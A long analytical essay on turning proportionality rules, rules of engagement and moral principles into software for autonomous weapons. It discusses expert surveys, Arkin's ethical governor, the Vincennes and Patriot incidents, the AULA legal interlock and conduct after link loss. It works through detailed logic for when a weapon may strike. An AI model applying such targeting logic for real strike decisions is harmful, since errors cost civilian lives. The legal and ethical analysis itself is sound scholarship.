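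Maathuis, in *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, avoids the multiplication by using a lookup table. It rates civilian injury, civilian death and military advantage as low, medium or high, and records damage to civilian objects as yes or no. Expert-based rules classify each of the 54 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 2) as proportional or disproportionate. Under these rules, 34 combinations are proportional when only physical injury counts, and 30 when psychological harm counts too.

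One merit of the table is that a lawyer can read all 54 rows and object to any of them. Maathuis's simulations add little. They treated every combination as equally likely, so the share of disproportionate attacks, 37.0% in the physical-only version and 44.4% in the other, is simply 20 and 24 rows out of 54. Her statistical tests show that the two tables differ, but neither table has been compared with the judgement of a court or a commander. She also describes the legal test as whether collateral harm outweighs the advantage, when the test is whether the harm is excessive in relation to it. Assigning the labels is still difficult, because someone must decide whether three deaths are "low" or "medium".

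### What scholars and officers answered

If experts agreed on how many deaths a given advantage could justify, an engineer could use their answer. The philosopher Daniel Statman and several colleagues studied whether they do. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) presents the peer-reviewed results, and *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a report in Hebrew, gives the full scenarios.

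The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American laypeople. Each read about a country defending itself against an unjustified invasion. In one scenario its army could strike the enemy's general headquarters, and in the other a fairly small air base. Both targets were next to a densely populated area, the chance to attack would probably be gone the next day, and there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who accepted that the target was legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, permissible with almost any number of civilian deaths, or permissible up to a number of deaths that they had to name. They could also decline to answer.

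The table gives the median number of deaths among those who named one, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

| Group | Headquarters | Air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| Laypeople | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

Even within the middle half of the academics' answers on the headquarters, the highest number is ten times the lowest. A tenfold increase in *k* would raise the limit for the rocket launcher from 3 deaths to 30.

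To measure agreement, Statman and his co-authors divided the interquartile range of the answers by the median and treated any ratio above 1 as too scattered. When they separated American experts from the rest, no group met that standard for either target. The non-American academics came closest, at 1.15 for the headquarters, and the American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 for the same target. American experts also accepted more deaths than the others.

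The experts understood the principle. They chose the extreme answers less often than laypeople and on average allowed more deaths for the more valuable target. The researchers also report that irrelevant details, such as which scenario came first, influenced academics and laypeople but not officers. That evidence is weaker because none of these effects is significant at the usual 5% level in the report's appendix.

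Several features of the study limit what an engineer can take from it. Only 66 of the 289 academics gave a number for the headquarters. The question left out injuries and damaged homes and described the headquarters' strategic value only as "considerable", so participants may have been picturing different advantages as well as applying different standards. A real commander would have maps, intelligence and a staff. In Just Security, a researcher who conducted a similar survey answers critics by defending the lack of context as a choice of method and rejecting the assumption that commanders never decide on such thin information. An engineer who has to supply both *A* and *k* still faces disagreement about both the advantage and the standard.

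Some of the spread may come from politics. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016), an earlier experiment on targeted killing with 331 legal experts, found that their judgements of proportionality depended on their policy preferences as well as the facts. PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) reports a similar pattern across six studies in Israel and the United States. If so, an engineer who averages expert answers will get a result that depends partly on the panel members' politics.

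Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue that experts can still reliably recognise harm that is grossly out of proportion, and that states should generally refrain from attacking in doubtful cases unless their survival is at stake. This suggests that software could block the worst strikes by applying a limit set at the level of harm almost everyone would call excessive, though a strike that stays under the limit could still be disproportionate. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later paper by researchers who ran the experiment, proposes looking at the rule through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. That approach may help in training officers, but it doesn't give programmers anything to compute.

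### Collateral damage estimates and cut-off values

Armed forces already estimate civilian harm numerically. In the American method of collateral damage estimation, analysts first ask whether the target has been identified and which civilian buildings are within reach of the weapon's effects. They then ask whether a different weapon, angle or time of day would spare those buildings, how many people would probably be inside, and which commander must approve the strike. The casualty figures come largely from tables of how many people usually occupy each type of building by day and by night.

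The result covers only part of one side of the legal comparison, because the published American method does not account for weapon malfunctions or for civilians who pass through unexpectedly.

Commands have often combined these estimates with a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from someone more senior. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, later said that a strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the defense secretary or the president.

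The cut-off determines who may approve a strike, not whether the strike is lawful. Suppose a command sets it at 10 civilian deaths. A strike that destroys a field kitchen and kills four civilians falls below the cut-off, but hardly anyone would call it proportionate. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a city may well be lawful even if it kills twelve, once the senior officer has considered it. If an engineer stores the number as "proportionality limit = 10", the weapon will attack the kitchen. The label will also mislead the next reviewer into thinking the law has changed when the command raises the figure to 20. The number belongs with the rules of engagement, next to the name of the officer who set it.

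The same caution applies to tests of AI models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* draws on military practice to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm. A model that stays below such a threshold is consistent with military practice, but it may not meet the treaty's requirements.

### Searching for the least harmful option

Arkin's ethical governor treats proportionality as a search. Once a proposed strike has passed the prohibitions and the obligation test, the program takes the most effective weapon on board and tries each release position from which it could destroy the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, scores the others for "carnage", and keeps the one with the lowest score. Then it checks whether that much damage is acceptable for a target of this importance, using a table whose values the researchers call purely hypothetical:

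| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

If the damage is too great, the program repeats the search with the next most effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the strike.

Computers are well suited to part of this task, choosing means and methods that limit civilian harm, as Article 57 requires. When two release positions would destroy the same target, software can compare the civilian harm from each without weighing lives against military advantage, and it can check far more positions than a pilot could.

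The published procedure, however, stops at the first weapon that passes the table, so it does not find the least harmful option. In the simulated attack on the convoy, the drone carried small missiles as well as 500-pound bombs. In the prototype's invented figures, a bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet, while a missile has a 20% chance and endangers civilians within 20 feet. The program chose a position for a bomb that put the people in the taxi at risk, but this counted as low damage, so it never tried the missiles. A commander might reasonably have rejected the missiles because they fail four times in five, but Article 57 requires someone to consider them. An engineer could correct this by making the program search every weapon, but would then again need an exchange rate between effectiveness and lives.

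The carnage score also includes expected casualties among enemy soldiers, whom the legal rule does not count. At necessity 5, the table permits every level of damage it contains, so the most important targets always pass the check, though the law has no such exemption. The necessity scale also has no unit, which makes it easy to describe scores inconsistently. The researchers call the convoy's score of 2 "relatively low" in one place and "moderate" in another.

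Even a perfect search would resolve only the question about precautions, because the least harmful way of destroying the field kitchen may still kill four people, which would be excessive.

### Assessing beforehand, or asking a person

A person can instead make the whole assessment before launch and give the weapon conditions on which it lapses. For the launcher beside the farmhouse, a commander might decide that destroying it justifies the risk to the eight people inside, and record that the decision no longer holds if:

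- twenty minutes have passed since someone last counted the people;
- the weapon's camera shows anyone arriving at the house;
- the launcher moves more than 50 metres;
- the enemy battalion that the launcher supports withdraws or surrenders.

The weapon can test the first three itself, but it needs headquarters to report the fourth, because military advantage depends on events elsewhere. A launcher, for example, looks the same on camera after the battalion it was covering has surrendered. Safeguards that check only for rising civilian harm will miss cases in which the harm stays the same and the advantage disappears. The commander therefore has to set a time after which someone must confirm the advantage again. If the weapon can strike more than once, the assessment should also cover each strike in turn, because destroying a third tank may achieve little after the column has turned back.

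Usefully, this encoding needs no coefficient for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, because the commander makes that comparison and the software checks facts. It works only where the commander can list in advance the changes that would affect the comparison, which is easier for one launcher beside one house than for any target that appears in a town over several hours.

Referring the decision to a person at the moment of use deals with changes that nobody listed in advance. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a planner and an AI assistant who assess proportionality together. The assistant loses autonomy as uncertainty rises. Under high uncertainty, an initially lawful balance breaks down as military advantage turns negative while expected harm stays high. This result comes partly from the equations, which make military advantage depend partly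 on authority, although in reality the value of destroying a launcher does not depend on who decides. The model shows that a designer can build in a rule for handing back control, but not that the person who takes over will judge well.

Whether the operator makes the judgement himself depends heavily on what he sees. If he sees only "2.4 expected deaths, limit 3, approve?" and has thirty seconds to respond, he is endorsing somebody else's comparison. To make his own, he needs to know that the figure of eight people is a guess from last night, what the launcher has been firing at, and what would happen if he waited an hour.

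### Precautions before and after the link fails

Commenting on the experiment by Statman and colleagues, the law professor Amichai Cohen argues that it focuses on the wrong source of protection for civilians. He thinks the proportionality rule protects them mainly by requiring commanders to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate. He adds that when international courts have convicted people of breaking the rule, the defendants had failed to take precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. In another comment, the legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer calls for planners to keep updating the estimate of harm until the last moment.

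Article 57 supports the idea of a continuing duty, since it requires "constant care" throughout military operations. Such care is difficult to maintain when a weapon can no longer communicate with its commander. For example, a weapon might be circling above the farmhouse with permission to strike until 14:30 when its link fails at 14:10.

The weapon can still take a second look from another angle to verify the target, and Arkin's design allows such manoeuvres when the classifier is not certain enough. But the weapon cannot contact the analyst who identified the launcher from an intercepted message. It should strike only if its sensors can confirm every fact the commander relied on, or if the commander decided before launch how long his information would remain valid.

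The weapon carries one warhead, so it has little choice of means. It can vary only the time and direction of the strike, or hold fire. If several targets would bring a similar military advantage, Article 57 also requires the attacker to pick the one that endangers civilians least. Someone at headquarters may know that the launcher will leave by an empty road at 15:00, in which case waiting would be much safer for the family. The weapon does not have that information, so the commander has to compare the alternatives before launching it.

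Suppose the unit planned to warn the family by telephone at 14:05 and strike once an observer had seen them leave, but the observer's report cannot get through after 14:10. Using a timer to treat the house as empty ten minutes after the call would be a poor substitute, because the family may have slept through it. Unless the weapon itself saw all eight people leave, the software should treat them as still inside.

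The loss of contact affects the duty to cancel most. The treaty limits the duty to verify to what is feasible, but it does not limit the duty to cancel in that way. If an officer at headquarters sees a school bus pull up at the farmhouse at 14:15, he knows that the strike must not go ahead but has no way to stop it. Artillery officers have the same problem with a shell in flight, but only for less than a minute, while here it would last until 14:30. The commander should count those minutes as part of the risk when he decides whether to launch.

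The safe default is for the weapon to stop attacking when its communications link fails. Armies object that an enemy could then defeat it with a radio jammer. That is a good reason to exempt a ship's missile-defence gun, but near an inhabited house the commander's assumptions go out of date within minutes, so an army that uses such a weapon there must accept losing the strike.

Under the 2012 version of the American directive, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms were not to select and engage targets after losing communications unless an authorised operator had already selected those targets. This would prevent a weapon from moving on to a second launcher, but not from firing at the first one after a school bus arrived. An engineer would have to add a separate condition about people nearby.

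## Writing rules of engagement as mission permissions

Much of a rules of engagement (ROE) card is easier to encode than Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Checking the rule "Do not engage anything within 500 metres of the bridge" requires a map, the target's position and a distance calculation. The rule covers one operation, so nobody has to foresee how it will apply in a different war. An engineer can also ask brigade headquarters what an unclear word means, but can't ask the diplomats who agreed the Protocol in 1977. Officers who follow the Sanremo handbook draft ROE by filling in blanks, as in a database form.

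Rules of engagement become difficult to encode when they depend on what someone else is about to do, or when events no longer match the rules-of-engagement card and soldiers fall back on self-defence or on what they think their commander wanted.

### From a line on the card to a record

The third line of the valley unit's card reads: "Before you engage a vehicle that is moving away from the front, obtain the brigade commander's approval for that engagement." A soldier reads this line together with the rest of the card and knows that it concerns military vehicles in Area North during the day. Software applies only what someone has written into the rule, so the record has to include everything the soldier takes for granted. With invented details, it might look like this:

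| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule and version | N-3, version 4, replaces version 3 |
| Issuing authority | Commander, 2nd Brigade |
| Permitted act | One strike on one vehicle |
| Target class | Military vehicle that has moved at least 300 metres further from the front in the last two minutes |
| Area | Area North, except within 500 metres of the bridge |
| Period | 06:00 to 18:00 |
| Approval required | Brigade commander, for a named vehicle, valid for ten minutes |
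| Expiry | 18:00 on Friday, unless brigade reissues the rule |
| If a fact is unknown | Hold fire and ask |

Whoever fills in the form has to make decisions that the card leaves open. "Moving away from the front" is now a measurable test, and a driver following a bend in the road may meet it by accident. Whether that matters depends on why brigade wanted the rule. If the commander wants to spare troops who are leaving the war, an occasional unnecessary call does little harm. If he suspects that the enemy is driving prisoners to the rear, he would also want a call about a truck that has stopped for fuel, but this test would miss the truck.

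Combined with the first two lines of the card, the rule becomes a single condition. Let *M* mean that the target is a military vehicle, *N* that it is in Area North, *d* its distance from the bridge in metres, *t* the time, *R* that it is moving away from the front, and *A* that the brigade commander has approved this strike within the last ten minutes. The card permits the strike only if

*M* and *N* and *d* > 500 and 06:00 ≤ *t* < 18:00 and (not-*R* or *A*).

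If the sensors cannot establish whether the vehicle is moving away, the software should treat *R* as true, so that the weapon requests approval.

The period limits when the weapon may fire, and the expiry date forces brigade to review the rule. Expiry is a safe default for permissions, because a weapon whose permission has lapsed holds fire, but it is dangerous for restrictions. If the ban on firing near the bridge expired on Friday and nobody renewed it, while the permission for Area North ran until Sunday, the weapon could attack the bridge on Saturday. An engineer can avoid this by storing each restriction inside the permission it limits, as the record above does, so that both lapse together.

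### Hostile act and hostile intent

Under the American standing rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces or against people and property they have orders to protect. Force used directly to impede the mission of US forces is also a hostile act. Service members at any level may decide, based on all the facts they know at the time, that a threat is imminent and so shows hostile intent.

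Sensors can detect some hostile acts well enough. A missile heading for a ship is the easiest case. Gunfire in a village is harder to classify because it could come from an ambush or from guests celebrating a wedding. For hostile intent, the Sanremo handbook gives examples such as aiming weapons, closing to within range to release them, and illuminating a ship with a targeting radar. An engineer could write a test for each of these, but the tests would detect only what an aircraft is doing, and hostile intent depends on what its pilot is about to do.

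On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The captain knew that the aircraft had taken off from an airfield that military jets also used. It was flying towards his ship and had not answered repeated radio warnings, most of them on a military frequency the airliner could not receive. Members of his crew also reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, but the Navy's investigation found from the ship's data that it had been climbing.

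People often correctly cite the case as one of human error under stress. Software would not have misread the altitude, but the other three indicators were accurate, so a program set to fire when three of the four were present would have destroyed the airliner even with perfect data. Requiring all four would have saved the airliner but also let through any attacker who flew level. As with the classifier that looks for fighters in the valley, the right setting depends on how many airliners and how many attackers use that airspace.

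Self-defence causes a further problem because the card's limits do not restrict it. If the software applies the 500-metre rule to every shot, an enemy gunner on the bridge can fire at the unit and the weapon will not respond. An exception could lift the card's limits whenever the unit is under attack, but a single false report of a hostile act would then remove the bridge's protection, the closing time and the need for the brigade commander's approval. It would be safer to let the weapon apply the exception by itself only against incoming missiles and shells, and to require a person to invoke it against anything else. The legal constraints stay in force in either case.

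### Commander's intent

Orders usually include a short statement of the commander's intent, which explains the operation's purpose so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. Suppose the intent in the valley is to keep the enemy from reaching the river before dark. If the column turns back at 14:00, a lieutenant who has read the statement may well let it go, even though the card still permits him to attack.

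Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. She concludes that commanders must be able to depart from a plan, and that autonomous systems need the same agility. An engineer can give a weapon part of this agility at fairly low risk by letting it use the commander's stated intent only to withhold force. A language model could compare a proposed strike with that intent and hold fire if the strike would no longer serve it. If the model could also use the intent to add targets, any misreading would produce a strike that no officer had authorised. Under this one-way rule, the weapon will miss opportunities that a good lieutenant would take.

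### Aegis doctrine statements

For decades, navies have let crews write conditional permissions for weapons. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, which the US Navy first sent to sea in 1983. Before or during a patrol, the crew can enter if-then rules called "doctrine statements". Each statement describes a radar track by features such as its identity, speed, height, bearing and range, and specifies what the system does with a matching track, from labelling it to firing at it without a further command. The crew can switch a statement on or off, and the captain remains responsible for what it does.

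A Navy specification for ship combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes the same practice in general terms. It requires the manual to explain how operators manually insert doctrine "to adjust and select automated system reactions to threats". To help supervisors develop the ship's doctrine, another chapter must describe the combat system's capabilities and limitations, including how equipment problems or bad weather reduce those capabilities. This requirement is sensible because someone who writes "fire at anything faster than *v* and lower than *h*" has to know how well the radar measures height in a storm.

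The precedent is a good one for missile defence at sea, where operators watch the screens, the statements concern measurable features, and few civilian objects look like a missile flying just above the waves. It is much weaker for a weapon over the valley, where the "if" part would need to pick out military trucks on a road that farmers also use. People on the *Vincennes* decided to fire on the Iranian airliner, so an automatic rule did not cause its loss.

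### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a land-based American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003 it destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board. On 2 April Patriot shot down an American Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

In the first case, the British board of inquiry found that Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles in use worldwide, and the Tornado's descent towards its airfield fitted them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States,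 so the crew had little information from other units. They believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

A record with all the fields in the table above would not have prevented this. The crew had authority to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, and that rule was reasonable. The fault was in the classification criteria for the target class, which were written to cover every possible war. The board thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. Whoever issues a mission's ROE should therefore also approve the classification criteria for each target class, and the record should name the version of the classifier.

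The operating settings made the error more likely to kill. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Patriot units dealt with nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Mistaking one friendly sortie in 4,500 for a missile would have produced about as many false alarms as there were real missiles. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

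### Mission plans that software executes

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a much more ambitious way to run ROE as software, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It is mainly meant for companies whose AI agents deal with one another, but the paper also applies it to armed forces. A planner would write the mission plan in the usual format and pair certain paragraphs with conditions a program can test. The approving officer would sign the plan cryptographically, and the ROE and commander's intent would also become signed clauses. A component outside the AI model, called the legal interlock, would test each act against the clauses before the system carries it out.

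The test can end in four verdicts: "allow", "deny", "forward" and "escalate". "Forward" passes the question to a central server, which holds information the weapon may lack, such as whether an officer has withdrawn the weapon's authority. "Escalate" sends the decision to a named person, either because a clause requires it or because the clauses do not settle the case. The case of the truck driving away from the front would be escalated. The brigade commander would receive a specification of the proposed strike, and if he approved, the interlock would permit only that strike, and not one on a second truck.

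An officer who receives too many cases may start approving them by reflex, so AULA limits the rate of escalations. If there are too many, it restricts what the system may do or requires a second approver. The paper acknowledges that the design records careless approvals but cannot prevent them. A clause could also require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer for chosen types of attack. The paper compares this with a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander had to match his half of the tally with the ruler's before mobilising fifty or more armoured soldiers, except in an emergency signalled by beacon fire.

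Authority can shrink but not grow as it passes down the chain of command. If a brigade holds permission for the set of acts *B*, a company for *C* and a weapon for *W*, then *W* ⊆ *C* ⊆ *B*. The company may limit the weapon to the eastern half of Area North but cannot extend the area, and a weapon that directs four smaller drones cannot give them more authority than it has. This matches the usual rule that subordinates may only tighten ROE. It also means that an officer who withdraws authority from one unit or weapon withdraws it from all those below it.

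That works only while messages get through. A weapon that has lost contact carries a signed copy of its clauses, and its authority ends when it reaches limits on area, time or target type that the plan sets in advance. Until then, brigade cannot cancel the mission, just as headquarters could not call off the strike beside the farmhouse. Bell (2025), a US Army colonel, calls in *Navigating the Minefield* for ROE adapted to autonomous weapons, which would permit only limited responses without communications, under strict conditions that people have programmed beforehand. AULA provides a mechanism for such conditions but does not specify how strict they should be. An "escalate" verdict also cannot reach anyone when the link is down, and the AULA paper leaves the interlock's behaviour in that case to be specified later. For a weapon, it would be sensible to treat the verdict as "deny".

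### A fictional rescue flight

The paper's worked military example is a fictional exercise called Operation ACME VIGIL, in which an unmanned search and rescue aircraft flies through mountains where it is expected to lose its link. Four clauses run on a dedicated chip inside the aircraft, which blocks any manoeuvre they don't permit. Two more run on the server and examine the flight's records once the link returns.

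Refusing a manoeuvre on a rescue flight may delay help, which can be serious, but the aircraft can usually try another route. A weapon's mistaken strike cannot be undone, so a clause that is checked against the records afterwards comes too late to protect anyone from it. The paper leaves the application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later publication. It also states that the commander and the legal officer remain responsible for judgements about distinction and proportionality, and that the weapon would still need a legal review.

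AULA has no test results yet, though simulations are under way. The paper presents its claims to prevent certain failures "by construction" as design claims that still need a formal specification. The nearest evidence it cites comes from Australia, where Kereopa-Yorke and Praino put a layer of fixed rules between users and four AI models that gave public-sector advice. Across about 12,600 scored responses, the layer improved every model. The researchers limit their recommendations to single answers and exclude systems that act on their own. An earlier study of a similar layer did not test what happens when an entry expires or a policy changes, which an army would need to know about encoded ROE.

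### Coalition caveats

A caveat is a limit that one government places on its own forces within a coalition. In Afghanistan, for example, several NATO governments restricted where their troops could fight. Caveats are difficult to manage even when officers can telephone each other. If one country's drone finds a target and another country's weapon attacks it within seconds, the software has to apply both countries' limits.

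AULA would record the caveats in an agreement between the two national systems, and each system's interlock would run the same version. Suppose an ally in the valley forbids the use of its surveillance data for attacks on retreating vehicles. The ally's drone may report the truck, but the agreement would block a request to guide a missile onto it. The brigade commander could not lift that block, because the caveat belongs to the ally's government.

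However, governments do not always want their partners to know their caveats. AULA lets a state prove that a private instruction exists without revealing its content. An ally then knows that the drone may refuse some requests but not which ones, so it cannot plan around the refusals. The state can avoid this problem by putting the caveat in the shared agreement, but then the caveat is no longer secret.

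### Advance control directives

The paper acknowledges that AULA's clauses are only as good as their drafting. Devitt is more concerned with how a commander arrives at them. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. The directive would govern an autonomous system when nobody can intervene because it is out of contact or acts too quickly.

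The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would run simulations that slow down a missile engagement or speed up months of undersea patrol, so that people could think through each decision at a human pace. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content. Several would fit into a machine-readable record, such as the authorised missions, the expected terrain and weather, and safety procedures, but others would not, such as the commander's goals and values, the risks he accepts, and the division of responsibility between him and the manufacturer. A program cannot execute a statement of values, but the statement could help the next officer amend a rule without defeating its purpose.

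The two proposals could work together, with the directive explaining the clauses that the interlock enforces. But Australia's published system of control for weapons places ROE at the last stage, the decision to employ a weapon, so a directive drafted during training would predate the rules it must comply with. The commander would have to revise it once the ROE were issued.

Devitt reports considerable evidence that the medical documents fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and a conversation beforehand cannot cover every combination of illness and treatment. She answers that planners can limit a machine to functions whose consequences they understand. This is persuasive for one of her examples, a torpedo sent to disable one ship, but less so for a weapon that circles over a road all afternoon. The comparison with medicine is also too favorable to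 the weapon, because a patient usually has a relative or doctor who can interpret the document when something unexpected happens, while the weapon's directive takes effect when no such person can be reached.

Devitt argues that anyone who thinks a particular use of autonomous weapons is justified should have to write down why. She does not argue that the weapons are justified.

### When the rules change during an operation

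At noon, brigade learns that engineers are repairing the bridge and widens the no-fire zone from 500 to 800 metres. The officer who issued the rule, or a superior, may make this change. A company commander could also have widened the zone on his own authority, but nobody below brigade could have narrowed it.

A digital signature is evidence that a change is genuine, but it proves only that somebody used the officer's key. *Law at the Speed of AI* recalls how the general Jin Bi doubted an order backed by a matching half-tally because the circumstances did not fit. According to the traditional account, the half-tally had been stolen. Software that accepts any correctly signed message does not check whether the order fits the circumstances. An army can partly make up for this by requiring a second officer to confirm any change that loosens a rule, while letting one officer tighten a rule immediately.

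Suppose three weapons are in the air, and one has been out of contact since 11:50. Two apply the new zone. The third still runs version 4, under which it may strike a truck 650 metres from the bridge, with the repair crew nearby. AULA would detect that two systems hold different versions by comparing their records, but in most cases only after an attack. It can block an attack beforehand if the attack needs several approvals, but only over a working link. The third weapon has no link, so the only protection is the expiry time of version 4. Until version 4 expires or the weapon confirms the update, brigade should keep the repair crew out of the old danger area.

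Changes that loosen a rule are less urgent. Brigade can send the new version in advance, wait until every weapon has confirmed it, and set a common time for it to take effect. When a change loosens one part of a rule and tightens another, as when the permitted area moves north, then until the changeover is complete the weapons can fire only where both versions permit it. If the old and new areas do not overlap, no weapon may fire during the changeover. Troops who depend on the weapons for support would need to know that before it begins.

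A software update to the classifier may also alter which objects count as military vehicles, even if the ROE stay the same. AULA treats an unauthorised change to the model as a reason to withdraw the system's authority, and a substantial change may also need a new legal review. After an authorised update, brigade should confirm the rule again, because it approved strikes on what the previous version classified as military vehicles.

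Governments under pressure also loosen rules deliberately. Bell points out that the United States supported treaty limits on submarine attacks against merchant ships, then abandoned them against Japan in the Second World War. The order went out within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, but each submarine's captain still had to carry it out. If ROE were encoded, one signed message could change how every weapon in a fleet behaves within minutes, and there would be no crew on board to question it.

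## Representing moral principles

No authority issued the principle that six soldiers in a truck should not be killed half an hour before a ceasefire, so an engineer who is unsure how to word it has nobody to ask. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) want robots to adhere to moral standards, "however defined". Somebody still has to define those standards, and a weapon would have different instructions about the same man depending on which of the best-known modern accounts of who may be killed in war it followed.

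### Walzer, McMahan and a conscript

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argues that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill one another, whichever government is in the wrong, because they threaten one another and hardly any of them chose the war. Jeff McMahan denies this in *Killing in War* (2009). A bank robber does not gain a right to shoot a guard who draws a gun, and McMahan thinks that invading soldiers are in much the same position. On his view, people become liable to be killed if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. A soldier who defends his country against an unjust invasion bears no such responsibility, so the invaders wrong him if they kill him.

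Suppose a nineteen-year-old conscript is guarding a fuel depot for an invading army. His government would have jailed him for refusing to serve, and he believes what it told him about the war. Walzer's account permits the defenders' weapon to strike him. McMahan's probably does too, but McMahan holds that ignorance and duress reduce a soldier's responsibility, and that the defenders should therefore accept some extra burden or risk to spare him. They might, for example, wait to burn the depot until the guard is off duty.

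If the conscript's country is instead the victim of the invasion, Walzer's instruction to the weapon stays the same, but McMahan's becomes "do not attack him at all". To encode McMahan's view, an engineer would need a variable for whether the weapon's owner is fighting a just war, and every government would set it to "true". McMahan himself thinks the law should keep treating both sides alike, partly because they would never agree on who was in the right. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins make a similar point in defence of equal standing in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, arguing that no international body with enforcement powers can settle which side's war is just.

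That makes Walzer's account much easier to program, but it is not evidence that the account is true. An army could still adopt the part of McMahan's view that calls for extra restraint towards soldiers who bear little responsibility. Conscripts and volunteers look the same on camera, but intelligence officers often know which enemy units consist of conscripts, and a commander could set stricter conditions for attacking those units.

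### Adding a prohibition

Each constraint record in Arkin and colleagues' ethical governor has a field for the rule's origin. An engineer could enter "moral" in that field and add a rule such as "do not attack soldiers who are moving away from the front within an hour of an agreed ceasefire" alongside the legal bans. The weapon can check the time and the direction of travel, and a reviewer can read the rule and object to it.

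But the moral reason for sparing the men was that they threatened nobody and their deaths would gain little, and the rule checks for neither. It would protect soldiers racing back to seize a hilltop but not army cooks asleep in a parked lorry. An engineer can add conditions for these cases but is unlikely to think of every case.

The doctrine of double effect is harder to write as a prohibition, because it depends on what a person intends. One test is to ask whether the plan would still work if the civilians were absent. Shelling an ammunition depot destroys the ammunition whether or not the family next door is at home, so their deaths are a side effect. If the plan is instead to break a garrison's morale by killing the family, it fails when the house is empty, so their deaths are the means. Planning software could run this test if staff recorded which effect of the attack is supposed to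 produce each military advantage.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett found a gap in this sort of reasoning. A commander could say that he only needs the family to *appear* dead until the garrison gives up, so their actual deaths are not part of his plan. Most people find this excuse absurd, but a program that relied on the commander's own description of his plan would accept it.

### Putting a price on harm

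A programmer can instead subtract a moral penalty from the value of each possible action and have the weapon choose the action with the highest score. One advantage is that the score can count enemy soldiers' lives, which the legal proportionality rule leaves out.

In the truck example, with invented numbers, the staff value the truck's destruction at 6 points. If the weapon waits until the six soldiers have climbed out, it still has a five in six chance of destroying the truck, so waiting is worth 5 points. If each soldier's death subtracts *w* points, striking now scores 6 − 6*w*, and the weapon waits when *w* is more than 1/6. At *w* = 1, waiting scores 5 points more than striking.

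If the truck is carrying a valuable radar and is worth 60 points, then at *w* = 1 striking now scores 54 and waiting scores 50, so the weapon strikes and kills the six men. Someone who judges actions by their results may accept this because much more was at stake. Someone who thinks the men have a right not to die needlessly will ask why a 10-point difference in expected value justifies killing them. However high the programmer sets *w*, a valuable enough target will outweigh it, so a points penalty cannot express a principle that someone regards as absolute. Nobody can say what *w* should be either, just as the experts could not agree on how many civilian deaths a headquarters was worth.

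### Learning from people's decisions

Software could also copy the judgements of people we trust, without anyone stating the principles behind them. In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to study this idea. The programme focuses on medical triage, where experienced medics disagree about whom to treat first and there may be no right answer. Researchers try to measure the attributes that shape a person's decisions, such as willingness to take risks, and to build software that decides as that person would. They then want to find out whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to software that matches them.

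In 2024 researchers led by Kitware, a software company working on the programme, published 62 triage scenarios labelled with six attributes, including fairness and moral desert. They prompted open language models, including Mistral and Llama 2, to decide in line with a given attribute, and found that this steered the models' choices. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do. The method is of more lasting interest because it treats moral disagreement as something to measure and reproduce.

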